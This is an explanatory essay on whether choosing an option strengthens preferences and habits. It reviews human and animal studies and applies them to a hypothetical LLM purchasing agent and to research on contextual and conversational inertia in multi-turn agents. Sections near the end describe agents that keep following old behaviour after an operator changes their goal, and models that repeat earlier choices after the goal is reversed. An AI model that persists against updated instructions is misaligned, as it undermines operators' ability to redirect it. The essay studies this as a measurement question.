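Unlike in the shapes study, ratings in this study did follow choices. When two options were equally good, people tended to give a higher estimate of the payout to the one they had chosen more often (r = 0.43). A pure choice trace wouldn't cause this, because it doesn't change how much people value an option. But the causation could run the other way, since someone who overestimated an option from the start would also choose it more often. The studies also differ in what people rated, since liking a shape is a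 matter of taste and a payout rate has a correct answer.

A 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues, described by Hornsby and Love, gives stronger evidence that choosing an option changes what people think of it. People picked between two hidden holiday destinations and then found out which one they had "chosen". The researchers had assigned the destinations at random, so the picks couldn't reflect existing preferences. People's later ratings still shifted in favour of the destination they believed they had picked.

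Whether people choose freely may also matter. In one of the older datasets that Wagner and colleagues reanalysed, the best option was sometimes unavailable, so people had to choose another. The choice-trace model fitted considerably better when these constrained choices left the trace unchanged. If the same were true of the cloud buyer, an order placed with B because A had no capacity would do little to make B a habit. The researchers say this effect needs further study.

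### Spread to related options

A choice trace changes only for options that someone has chosen or rejected. In the model by Hornsby and Love, a choice also affects related options, because every option is a point in a space of attributes, such as the price and sweetness of a drink. A person has an ideal point in that space and pays more attention to some attributes than to others. The closer an option is to the ideal point, the more likely the person is to choose it.

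After each choice, the model moves the ideal point and shifts attention in whatever direction would have made that choice more likely. One simulation ran 10,000 choices between two kinds of option that had the same average on one attribute and differed clearly on the other. The simulated chooser started in the middle, with no preference. A few early choices happened to favour one kind, and the chooser then developed a strong preference for it. It also came to pay more attention to the attribute on which the two kinds differed, as a beer drinker might come to care about a brand's label if the beers taste alike.

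The researchers then tested whether people's preferences spread like this. In an online experiment, about 1,000 participants designed a toy robot by picking its features. They then saw a second robot made from all the features they had rejected. Both robots turned around to reveal random patterns on their backs, and participants ranked the patterns. They preferred the pattern found only on their own robot to the one found only on the other (effect size r = 0.39). They also preferred it to a pattern that both robots shared, but only slightly (r = 0.09).

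Unfortunately, the second robot frowned, and people were told that it disliked their design. They also had to click on their own robot to reassure it. Disliking the rude robot could be enough to make its pattern less attractive, even if choosing had no effect.

The second experiment used political candidates. About 950 Americans voted for one of two candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether he preferred cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed randomly assigned, opposing views on abortion, immigration or trade. Participants rated their own agreement with the right-wing view from 1 to 100. The median rating was 56 among people whose candidate held that view and 39 among people whose candidate held the left-wing view.

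Random assignment makes this result more convincing, because people couldn't have voted for views they hadn't yet seen. The shift came mostly from people who identified as Republicans, whose median moved from 49.5 to 82. Among Democrats it moved from 31.5 to 40, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). But everyone had voted, and the question referred to "your candidate", so people might have shown the same loyalty to a candidate the experimenters had simply assigned them. The researchers measured agreement immediately after the vote, so the result doesn't show that the change lasts.

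Hornsby and Love also point to a 2017 study of 283,000 British supermarket shoppers by Riefer and colleagues. The more times in a row shoppers had bought the same product, the more likely they were to buy it again. Self-reinforcing preferences would produce this pattern over months of purchases. But a shopper who has bought the same coffee ten times in a row is also more likely than most to have preferred it before the first purchase.

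## Other reasons why choices repeat

A fixed preference, such as a shopper's lasting taste for one coffee, is enough to make choices repeat. Suppose the cloud buyer picks supplier A for 90 percent of its orders, choosing independently each time. Two successive orders then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. The agent repeats itself this often from the start, so its consistency does not tend to rise.

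Comparing what the agent does after an order with A and after an order with B is more informative. An agent with a fixed preference has the same 90 percent chance of choosing A in both cases, whereas an agent with a self-reinforcing preference is more likely to choose A after an order with A than after one with B. But an agent like this places only about four of its first forty orders with B, so there are few chances to see what it does after choosing B.

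### Mixed populations

Pooling the logs of many agents can make earlier choices seem to influence later ones even when they don't. Suppose half the agents order A 90 percent of the time, the other half order B 90 percent of the time, and no order affects any later one. In the pooled log, an agent's next order is for A 82 percent of the time after an order for A, but only 18 percent of the time after an order for B. The previous order predicts the next one because it shows which kind of agent is probably placing both.

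A longer streak is stronger evidence that the agent favours A, so the chance of another A rises with the streak. The self-reinforcing buyer from the previous section, which started out indifferent, produces much the same pattern:

| Orders so far, all for A | Chance of another A: mixed population, fixed preferences | Chance of another A: self-reinforcing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
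| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

An operator who saw either column might conclude that purchases build loyalty. The British supermarket shoppers could have produced their streaks in either way.

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) calls the two processes true and spurious state dependence. In true state dependence, an experience changes a person's later behaviour, so an otherwise identical person without the experience would behave differently. In spurious state dependence, people differ in some lasting way that the researcher hasn't measured, and past experience predicts the future only because it reflects that difference. The distinction matters for policy because a short-term jobs programme can have lasting benefits if being out of work makes people more likely to be out of work again, but not if some people are just more prone to unemployment.

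Heckman's remedy is to follow each person over time and allow each their own baseline. In the simplest version, whether person i works in period t is

d(i,t) = f(i) + s × (number of earlier periods in which i worked) + u(i,t)

Here d is 1 if the person works and 0 otherwise, f(i) is their baseline and u(i,t) is random variation. If s is above zero, past work makes later work more likely. If a researcher uses one average baseline for everyone, the random term includes the differences between people. People with high baselines have also worked more in the past, so the estimate of s is too high. Among married women past their childbearing years, Heckman found that past work did make later work more likely, but that methods that controlled poorly for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

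Studying each agent separately introduces a smaller error in the opposite direction. In a series of n independent choices, the share of A's among choices that follow an A is on average 1/(n - 1) lower than the share among choices that follow a B, because the A that begins a comparison can't also be the choice that follows it. The difference is about 0.03 for forty orders but 0.14 for eight, so a collection of short logs could hide a modest effect.

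Some kinds of self-reinforcement are impossible to detect in a single log, however long. Heckman illustrates true state dependence with a variant of the Pólya urn. The classic urn can start with one red ball and one black. After each draw, you put the ball back and add another of the same colour. After r red draws and k black ones, the chance that the next ball is red is (r + 1)/(r + k + 2).

Another setup uses a large collection of urns whose contents never change, with every share of red from 0 to 1 equally common. If you pick one urn at random and draw r reds and k blacks from it, the chance of red on the next draw is again (r + 1)/(r + k + 2). Any sequence of colours has the same probability in both cases, so no statistic can tell the two cases apart.

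Repeated restarts distinguish a Pólya urn from an unchanging one, because the Pólya urn settles on a different share of red each time and the unchanging urn settles on the same share. An operator can run this test on an AI agent by restarting it with an empty record, which is not possible with a person's working life.

### Falling noise

Consistency can also rise because the chooser becomes less random. If the cloud buyer always values A at 0.2 more than B, raising b from 2.5 to 10 lifts its expected consistency from 0.53 to 0.79, as in the earlier example.

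Nakao and colleagues concede that their measure can't rule this out. They add that falling noise might itself count as a kind of choice-based learning, if making decisions helps people recognise what they already prefer. But such learning wouldn't turn an accidental first choice into a lasting preference.

Less noise makes choices more consistent only if the agent already values one option more than the other. If the agent values two suppliers equally, the softmax rule gives each a probability of one half whatever b is, and consistency stays at 0.5. If it values A at 0.2 more, every copy of the agent chooses A more consistently as noise falls. With strong self-reinforcement, some copies would settle on B instead. So if copies start out identical and face the same suppliers but settle on different ones, that is evidence against falling noise as the only cause.

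Comparing orders that follow an A with orders that follow a B can mislead here. Suppose the first half of a long log comes from the noisier period, with b at 2.5, and the second half from the steadier one, with b at 10. Over the whole log, A gets 77 percent of the orders that follow an A and 68 percent of those that follow a B. The previous order seems to matter, but only because an order for A is more likely to come from the steadier half. Pooling two periods produces the same false pattern as pooling two kinds of agent.

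### Drifting values

Values can also change for reasons unrelated to choosing. Someone who has been choosing between snacks for half an hour may start to want something salty, and will then pick salty snacks for a while.

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, by Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, looks for shifts in preference in data from an earlier experiment. Thirty people had stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. Sixty of the pairs came up twice. People were more likely to make the same choice both times if the two choices were close together (p < 0.0001), so their preferences seem to have shifted during the session.

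To track these shifts, the researchers started with the prices each person had stated. After every choice, they raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18, and the updated values predicted choices better than the stated prices did.

This looks like choice-based learning, but it could also happen if values were fixed and people had stated them inaccurately, because each choice would then reveal a little more about the true values. So the researchers also ran the procedure backwards, from the last choice to the first. With fixed values, the direction shouldn't matter, but the backward version fitted worse (p < 0.0001). It also fitted worse in a second dataset, but not in a third, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

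The backward test is good evidence against fixed values, but it doesn't show that choosing changed them. Zylberberg and colleagues also built a model in which a snack's value changes at random while the person considers it, then resumes from where it stopped when the snack next appears. In this model, choosing a snack doesn't affect its value. When they applied their updating procedure to choices simulated from this model, they again found positive updates for every participant and a better fit forwards than backwards. A choice predicted later ones because it reflected what the simulated person valued at the time.

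A cloud buyer's choices could drift in a similar way if the suppliers' prices changed. Suppose the buyer picks whichever supplier is currently cheaper 90 percent of the time, and there is a 5 percent chance between one order and the next that the other supplier becomes cheaper. Successive orders then match 79 percent of the time, orders ten apart 61 percent, and orders forty apart about half. These rates are the same early and late in the log, so consistency does not tend to rise.

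An agent that has locked in would still match its earlier orders many orders later. But weak self-reinforcement also produces streaks that end, so a mismatch between distant orders doesn't rule it out. If the log includes prices, the operator can compare only orders for which the same supplier was cheaper, and the apparent influence of the previous order disappears. The operator can't do this if the cause of the drift isn't in the log. Giving each agent its own baseline doesn't solve the problem either, because the baseline moves. Heckman found this in the employment data, where unmeasured differences between women faded over time.

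### What remains of the free-choice experiments

Older experiments on choice and preference had a related problem. In a free-choice experiment, which Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. For about fifty years, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

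In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the same result would occur even if preferences never changed, as long as ratings contain some noise and choices partly reflect preferences. Suppose someone rates two posters a 7 but likes one slightly more. They will probably choose that one. When they rate the posters again, with fresh noise, it will probably get the higher rating.

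Their proof generalises this example. Suppose people rate item x above item y by d. If preferences are stable and ratings are unbiased, the average gap in their second ratings is still d. But people who choose x tend to like it more, relative to y, than people who choose y do. The second gap therefore averages more than d among those who choose x, and less than d among those who choose y. In both groups, the chosen item's average rating rises relative to the rejected item's, although nobody's preferences have changed.

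Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. But Chen and Risen also tested the criticism of the experiments directly, so it doesn't rest on the theorem alone. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking, in which the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. For the other half, who chose after the second ranking, the print they later chose had already gained 1.75 places. Their choice can't have caused this earlier change, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

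In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would definitely receive the print they chose. The gain was 1.94 places for those who chose between the two rankings and 0.94 for those who chose after both (p = 0.06), so choosing may have a real effect.

The same mistake is possible without ratings. In an experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two items they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected item and a third item. They picked the rejected item 37 percent of the time, which looks like a change in preference if we expect 50 percent. But if a child has a fixed ranking of items A, B and C, choosing A over B leaves three of the six possible rankings (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only ABC puts B above C. If all six rankings were equally likely at first, a child whose preferences never changed would pick B over C a third of the time. Similarly, a cloud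 supplier that has just lost one comparison is more likely than average to lose the next.

Measuring the change in consistency avoids this flaw, because fixed preferences with constant noise give the same expected score in both halves of a series. Researchers have also corrected the free-choice design by subtracting the change found in people who choose last, or by having people choose blindly, as in the experiment with hidden holiday destinations. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) combined four corrected experiments and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional design. They also point out that the holiday result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which makes it weaker evidence than it first appears.

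In a later and much larger meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that selective publication explained it. Choosing therefore probably changes people's preferences, but by less than the older experiments suggested.

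Choosing an option may not strengthen people's preference for it in every kind of choice. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no such effect for lotteries with real money. People first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly worse or plainly better. The researchers assigned the worse or better lottery at random, which let them control whether someone chose or rejected the target without deceiving them. People then chose between the target and a third lottery, with neither plainly better. Over eight such choices, people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

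The analysis covered 586 people, after the researchers excluded anyone who had picked a plainly worse lottery. In four of the eight pairs, at least 86 percent of people picked the target anyway, which left little room for an effect. In the other four, the differences were between 0 and 3 percentage points. Picking a plainly better lottery also involves no dilemma, so we can't infer from the result whether people adjust their preferences after giving up something they wanted.

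### Assigning the first choice

Another way to separate the effect of a choice from the preference behind it is to make the first choice for people. Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016), in *Inertia and Decision Making*, did this with 45 students who drew balls from two urns and earned 18 cents for each ball of the winning colour. One urn held four winning balls out of six and the other held two out of six, but the students didn't know which was which. They drew a ball, put it back and drew again. In every other round, the experimenters chose which urn they drew from first.

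After a winning ball, the best choice was to stay with the same urn, and after a losing ball, it was to switch. The stakes were equal in both cases, since the better urn offered a 5/9 chance of winning and the other 4/9. Students chose the wrong urn 22.0 percent of the time when they should have switched, but only 10.2 percent of the time when they should have stayed. The difference was there even when the students hadn't picked the first urn themselves:

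| First draw | Errors when switching was best | Errors when staying was best |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 23.7% | 8.8% |
| Assigned | 21.3% | 11.6% |

This suggests that people tend to repeat a choice even when it was assigned to them. However, switching was best only after a loss, so the extra errors could partly reflect how people respond to losing.

A second experiment included situations in which people should have switched after a win and stayed after a loss. When the 25 people who sometimes entered this situation by choice had chosen their first draw, they made errors 74.2 percent of the time when they should have switched and 48.1 percent when they should have stayed. When their first draw was assigned, their error rates were 63.3 and 60.2 percent, which is not a significant difference. The usual habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss was always wrong in this situation.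 Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that this stronger habit may have partly hidden a subtle tendency to repeat.

People may repeat free choices more because they want to be consistent with their own decisions. In support of this, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about the desire for consistency made more errors when they should have switched.

A fixed preference could also be part of the reason people repeat free choices more often than assigned ones. Suppose someone picks the left urn 90 percent of the time, whatever has happened before. They will repeat a free first choice 82 percent of the time. If the experimenter assigns the first urn, left and right equally often, the same person will repeat it only 50 percent of the time. A fixed preference can't make people repeat evenly assigned choices more than half the time.

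## Human habits and learned policies compared

Psychologists usually call an action a habit only if the situation triggers it automatically, whether or not the person still wants the result. An action is goal-directed if it depends on knowing what it leads to and wanting that result now. People may therefore repeat a choice, even one that an experimenter made for them, without acting out of habit. For example, a shopper who has bought the same coffee for ten years because they like it is acting in a goal-directed way, and would stop buying it if they stopped liking coffee.

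A reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, following a 2019 paper by Balleine and Dezfouli, lists other typical features of habits: fast execution, an unvarying form and the "chunking" of several actions into one sequence. A consistent series of choices shows at most one of these features.

### Tests for habit

The standard test for a habit is outcome devaluation, in which researchers make a reward worthless and see whether the action persists. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then either let them eat their fill of pellets or pair the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. They then return the rats to the lever but deliver no pellets, so the rats can't learn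 anything new about what pressing leads to. Moderately trained rats press less once they no longer want the pellets, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, so psychologists call their behaviour a habit.

The other main test, contingency degradation, changes the link between the action and the reward. If food starts to arrive just as often when the rat doesn't press, pressing is pointless and a goal-directed rat should slow down. Researchers measure the link as

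ΔP = P(reward if the animal acts) - P(reward if it doesn't)

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used this test on people over three days. When a shape appeared on a screen, participants could press a key once per second to earn coins. During training, pressing paid out 60 percent of the time and not pressing never paid out, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, the rate for pressing stayed at 60 percent but the rate for not pressing rose to 90 percent, so ΔP was -0.3 and participants could earn more by not pressing.

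Participants trained with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, they pressed in about 90 percent of the available seconds for the heavily trained shape and 88 percent for the less trained one. When the rule changed, these rates fell to 38 and 36 percent, so the extra training made no detectable difference. Two further experiments, with 57 and 147 participants, also found no effect of overtraining.

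Anyone who saw only the training data might have taken such steady pressing for a habit. The cloud buyer's forty identical orders are just as inconclusive, because nothing during them gave a goal-directed buyer a reason to stop. Even if the supplier had become less reliable, staying with it could have been sensible. Molinero and colleagues make a similar point about earlier studies that lowered ΔP but kept it above zero, since pressing still made the reward more likely.

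Some participants kept pressing after the rule changed, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced coins. They were pursuing the right goal with outdated information, which looks the same as a habit unless researchers ask people what they believe.

### The difficulty of producing habits in people

De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016 to try to produce habits in people by overtraining them, and failed each time. Only one published study had succeeded, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, with 31 participants. Two of the five experiments were attempts to replicate it.

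In one experiment, people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn. One group trained for one day and made about 2,100 presses on average, while the other trained for three days and made about 11,400. Everyone then ate as much as they wanted of one of the snacks. Both groups cut back on pressing for that snack, and there was moderate evidence that the amount of training made no difference. In a final test under time pressure, participants responded on about 22 of 27 trials for the snack they still wanted and on fewer than three of 27 for the other.

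The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. They also point to evidence that rats stay goal-directed even after extensive training if they can choose between two responses while learning. This is a reason to doubt that forty purchases would create a habit, because a buyer always has a choice between suppliers.

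More recent experiments have had some success in inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game in which people became less sensitive to devaluation the longer they trained. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude around half the participants in one experiment and 30 percent in another. Repetition can therefore produce habits in people, but far less reliably than the rat experiments had suggested.

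It is also unclear whether habit tests all measure the same thing. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, gave over 200 people six habit tasks. People who seemed habitual in one task were hardly more likely to seem so in another, and no task had more than a weak correlation with the habits people reported in daily life. Someone who keeps pressing after devaluation may have a strong habit or weak control over their actions, and the test can't distinguish the two.

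### What a habit stores

Psychologists also disagree about what people learn from repeating an action. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) describes one account, in which a habit is a stored, or cached, value. A person learns from past rewards how good an action tends to be in a given situation, then acts on that value without working out what the action will achieve this time. Reinforcement learning researchers call this model-free learning, because it needs no model of how actions lead to results.

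On the other account, a habit stores only how often someone has taken an action in a given situation. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) recounts that over a century ago Edward Thorndike proposed that people repeat actions that bring rewards (the law of effect) and that they also repeat past actions regardless of reward (the law of exercise). Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig revived the second idea in a 2019 model of habits without values. According to Nebe and colleagues, simulations of this model showed that a process based only on frequency could reproduce the main findings of habit experiments. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that if repetition alone can form habits, equating habits with model-free learning is a mistake.

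Both kinds of habit would persist in a devaluation test, because neither depends on what the person wants now. They respond differently once the person experiences the bad result. Suppose an agent has a cached value of 0.9 for ordering from supplier A, and A's service then becomes worthless. With a learning rate of 0.2, two bad orders lower the value to 0.72 and then 0.58. If the agent instead has a choice trace of 0.9, the same two orders raise it to 0.92 and then 0.94, so only this second agent has a self-reinforcing preference.

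Nebe and colleagues found some support for the repetition account. In one task, they varied the reward for an option separately from how often people chose it in training. People later favoured options they had chosen more often, even after the analysis accounted for reward. In another task, people followed instructions to choose certain options and received no reward. They still chose the more practised options more often afterwards, although the effect was only just significant (p = 0.039). Frequent choosing did not detectably raise people's ratings of the options in either task.

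The evidence from the computational models is less clear. In the researchers' planned comparison, a model with reward learning alone clearly fitted best for 140 of 213 people. When an unplanned comparison added a model with a fixed trade-off between reward and repetition, that model fitted best for 211. The choices themselves are better evidence because the modelling result depends heavily on how the researchers combined reward and repetition.

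In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for a repetition signal in the brains of mice. The mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and went left or right for a reward. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, rose when the mice moved towards one side. This signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected had no detectable effect on the signal, although dopamine is best known for signalling such differences.

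The researchers concluded that the signal measures how unexpected an action is, much like the difference between the latest choice and the running record in a choice-trace model. They then boosted dopamine in this region as mice made their choices. This did not change the choice in progress, but the mice became more likely to repeat that choice over the session. It had no such effect in a separate task where the mice could choose freely. The signal therefore seems to strengthen the link between a particular sound and an action, rather than the action in general.

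A simulated mouse that learned only from this signal never mastered the task, because it began by choosing at random and then kept repeating those choices. The mouse learned faster from the signal and rewards together than from rewards alone. The connection to habits is less direct, because it rests on models in which links formed this way persist when a reward loses its value.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found a similar combination in people. She analyzed seven datasets covering 594 participants, who learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. People avoided keys that had already proved wrong when they had only two or three pictures to learn, but they seemed to lose this ability with six pictures in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, people's late mistakes even tended to repeat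 their earlier ones.

The best model combined a fast but limited working memory, which learned from feedback, with a slow process that strengthened whichever key a person pressed for a picture, right or wrong. On its own, the slow process would perform at chance. But working memory helps people choose correct keys early on, and the slow process then makes them more likely to repeat those choices. This can look just like learning from reward. Collins cautions that reward learning may play a larger part in other tasks, and that a version of it she didn't test might explain the errors.

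### How a language-model agent differs

People and mice can learn with every repetition, but a language model's lasting learning happens mostly in training. When developers train a model to imitate recorded text, each step makes the recorded action more likely, whether or not the action worked, and the increase is larger if the model had given it a low probability. This signal is close to the one in the mouse experiment, while training with rewards is closer to the law of effect. With either method, the weights are usually fixed before the cloud buyer places its first order, so any habit-like leaning from training is a fixed preference.

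Human habits also last. In the primate equivalent of the brain region that Greenstreet and colleagues studied, links between a stimulus and an action can persist for more than 100 days without reward. If an agent's tendency to repeat choices comes only from its record of past orders, the operator can remove that tendency by deleting the record. The operator can also copy the record into another agent, which no one can do with a person's habits.

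Many psychologists think that people and rats have separate habitual and goal-directed systems. Experiments that damaged parts of rats' brains support this view. Habitual errors are also easier to see when people have less than about 600 milliseconds to prepare a response, presumably because deliberate control is too slow to prevent them. A typical language-model agent, by contrast, uses the same weights and the same record of past actions whether it answers at once or reasons at length first. An agent would have something closer to a separate habit system if its software ran a saved procedure without calling the model.

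Habits save people mental effort, which may be part of the reason they form. A language model needs about as much computation to write its fortieth order to supplier A as to write one to supplier B. Repetition saves computation only if the agent reasons less before ordering or reuses a saved procedure. A growing record of past orders also takes more computation to read.

So there is little reason to expect a language-model agent to form habits gradually, as people do, or to keep them between sessions. But taking an action may still make an agent more likely to repeat it, whatever the outcome. A choice-trace model could describe this effect in an agent as well as in a person, although the cause would be different. The two tests for habit also apply to agents, because they depend only on behavior when circumstances change.

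### Changing an agent's goal

The nearest equivalent of devaluation for an AI agent is to change its goal or instructions and see whether the old behaviour persists. In some experiments on people, researchers similarly just announce that a reward has lost its value. Suppose the cloud buyer has ordered from supplier A forty times because A was cheapest. The operator then tells it that price no longer matters and that all data must stay in Europe, which only supplier B can guarantee. If the agent still orders from A, it is not following its new goal.

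This could happen because the agent misunderstood the instruction or because it favours A regardless of its record. The operator can check the first possibility by asking the agent which supplier meets the new requirement, and the second by giving the same instruction to a copy with an empty record. If the copy picks B and the original stays with A, the record is probably responsible. The parallel with overtraining would be closer if the agent were also more likely to persist after forty orders than after four. As with the rats, the operator should withhold the results of new orders during the test, since the agent could learn to switch from an error message from A.

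Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied something similar in conversations. They divided maths and coding problems into pieces and gave them to language models one piece per message. In a second version, which used only maths problems, the first message contained the whole problem with some facts wrong, and later messages corrected the errors. For comparison, the models also received all the correct information in a single message.

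The models did much worse in conversation. With a simulated user, Llama 3.1 8B solved 78.2 percent of maths problems when it received all the information at once, but only 44.3 percent when the information arrived in pieces. In one example, a model calculating the cost of a course of physical therapy assumed partway through that insurance would pay 80 percent, which the user had never mentioned. When the user supplied the last missing fact, the model kept this assumption and answered $600 instead of $3,000.

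Chen and colleagues call this tendency to stick to earlier reasoning contextual inertia. They had GPT-4o judge what caused wrong final answers to problems that a model usually solved in a single message. GPT-4o attributed roughly 70 to 90 percent of the errors to the model's earlier replies. The figure was still over 70 percent for GPT-5-mini and o3, which were more capable but are now well behind the frontier. Reasoning at length before answering, as o3 does, evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

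The researchers reduced it by retraining the models, rewarding final answers that the original model would have been likely to give if it had received the whole problem at once. Llama 3.1 8B then solved 65.4 percent of the maths problems in conversation, while its score when given each problem in a single message fell slightly, to 75.4 percent.

An experiment that changed only the model's earlier replies would give stronger evidence of a cause than GPT-4o's judgements do. Unlike the single messages, the conversations included those replies and also spread the facts over several messages. Spreading out the facts could have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

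Even if the earlier replies were the only cause, this would not yet be a habit. The researchers didn't test whether a model is less likely to drop an assumption it has repeated ten times than one it has made once. The goal also stayed the same throughout each maths problem, and only the facts changed. A model that overlooks a correction is more like the participants who kept pressing because they still believed that pressing produced coins.

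The models could also be misled by earlier replies they had not written. Chen and colleagues trained some models on conversations produced by another model, keeping only those after which the model in training did worse than with a single message. This worked about as well as training on the model's own conversations. Qwen 2.5 3B's average score on three tests rose from 43.9 percent to 57.2 percent with its own conversations and to 55.3 percent with those from a Llama model. In choice-based learning, the act of choosing must itself cause the effect, but a similar effect seems to occur here when a model reads replies it did not choose.

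## How an agent's past actions can shape its later ones

An agent's earlier action can affect a later one only if it leaves a trace. The action may still be in the agent's context, where it can influence later choices until the session ends. The agent's software may have saved it in a memory that the agent reads in later sessions. Or the developer may have used it to train the next version of the model, in which case it influences every copy of that version.

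### Actions still in the context

During a session, the agent's replies accumulate in its context. Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in their context, and they may treat their earlier replies as examples too, even poor ones.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, call this tendency conversational inertia. They looked for it in the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Tokens in a new reply drew heavily on tokens near the same position in earlier replies. As sessions grew longer, the agent's own replies received a growing share of attention, while the share for the user's messages stayed about the same.

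Earlier research found components of language models, called induction heads, that copy patterns in the context. If the cloud buyer's record contains "supplier: A" several times and the model has just written "supplier:", an induction head makes "A" more likely to come next.

Attention patterns are only correlational evidence, though. Replies with the same format tend to line up position by position, and a model can attend to an earlier reply without repeating the action in it. Wan and colleagues say they have not established a cause.

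Another experiment measured how well agents performed when they could see less of their history, using eight kinds of task that included mazes, online shopping and household chores in a text-based world. In one condition, the agent saw its full history. In another, it saw only the last six rounds. In a third, when the history reached 12 rounds, the software deleted all but the latest one.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
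|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Periodic clearing gave all three models in this table their best average scores, but besides affecting inertia, it removes old observations and shortens the input, and models can do worse with long inputs for reasons unrelated to inertia. Giving Qwen3-8B a written summary of the deleted rounds made almost no difference (68.8), so clearing probably hadn't removed much useful information. But GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on the household tasks (62.0 against 54.5) and the shopping tasks (45.5 against 39.8).

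In another comparison, the model chose an action twice at the same point in a task, once with its full history and once with only the recent rounds. The researchers kept the pairs in which the two actions differed, then trained the model to prefer the action it had chosen with the shorter history. The training used no information about which action worked better.

Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5 when its history was cleared periodically, and from 54.4 to 59.0 when it kept its full history. Its attention to matching positions fell by more than 10 percent, while its attention to earlier replies as a whole fell by less. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.6 points with periodic clearing and lost 0.4 with its full history.

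Both actions in a pair were taken in the same situation, so the situation can't explain why they differed. But the longer history contained more observations as well as more of the agent's own actions. If the model sampled its actions with some randomness, as it did in the performance tests, it would also sometimes act differently on two attempts with identical histories.

A small maze experiment is more informative because it changed the earlier moves. Every episode began at the same position with the same goal, but the agent's record contained either four sensible moves (left, left, up, up) or four useless ones (right, left, right, left). After the useless moves, an agent that saw its last six rounds finished the maze in 3.1 percent of 64 episodes. When the record was cleared periodically, it finished in 32.8 percent.

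The agent could see only the last six rounds, so the planted moves dropped out of view after a few steps. After that, they could affect the agent only through its own later moves, which presumably continued the pattern. An agent that copies "right, left, right, left" never makes the same move twice in a row, so a simple count of consecutive repeats would miss this influence.

These models are all well behind the frontier. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash) on 25 tasks from psychology, and varied how much of the session each agent could see. One task was a two-stage game that began with a choice of doors, and another was a card game in which some decks paid better than others. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate neural network on each task to imitate human choices.

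| What the agent could see | Repeated its first choice in the door game | Switched decks in the card game |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier rounds | 36–48% | 14–33% |
| The last six records | 62–88% | 2–17% |
| The full history | 67–96% | 3–20% |
| Network imitating people | 49% | 49% |

When given a history, all three models repeated their first choice in the door game more often than the humans they were compared with. Rewards had only a small effect on whether they repeated it. In the card game, some of the extra repetition was probably sensible, because agents with a full history picked the better decks 70 to 91 percent of the time across the three models, compared with 53 to 61 percent for agents with no history.

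The door game also included a test similar to the changed-goal test from the previous section. When the game reversed the goal after a rewarded round, people chose the same door again only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 81 to 99 percent of the time in seven of the eight memory set-ups the researchers tried with them.

This looks a lot like habit, but the history included results as well as choices, so the agents may instead have drawn the wrong conclusion from the results. Each set-up also ran only five times per task.

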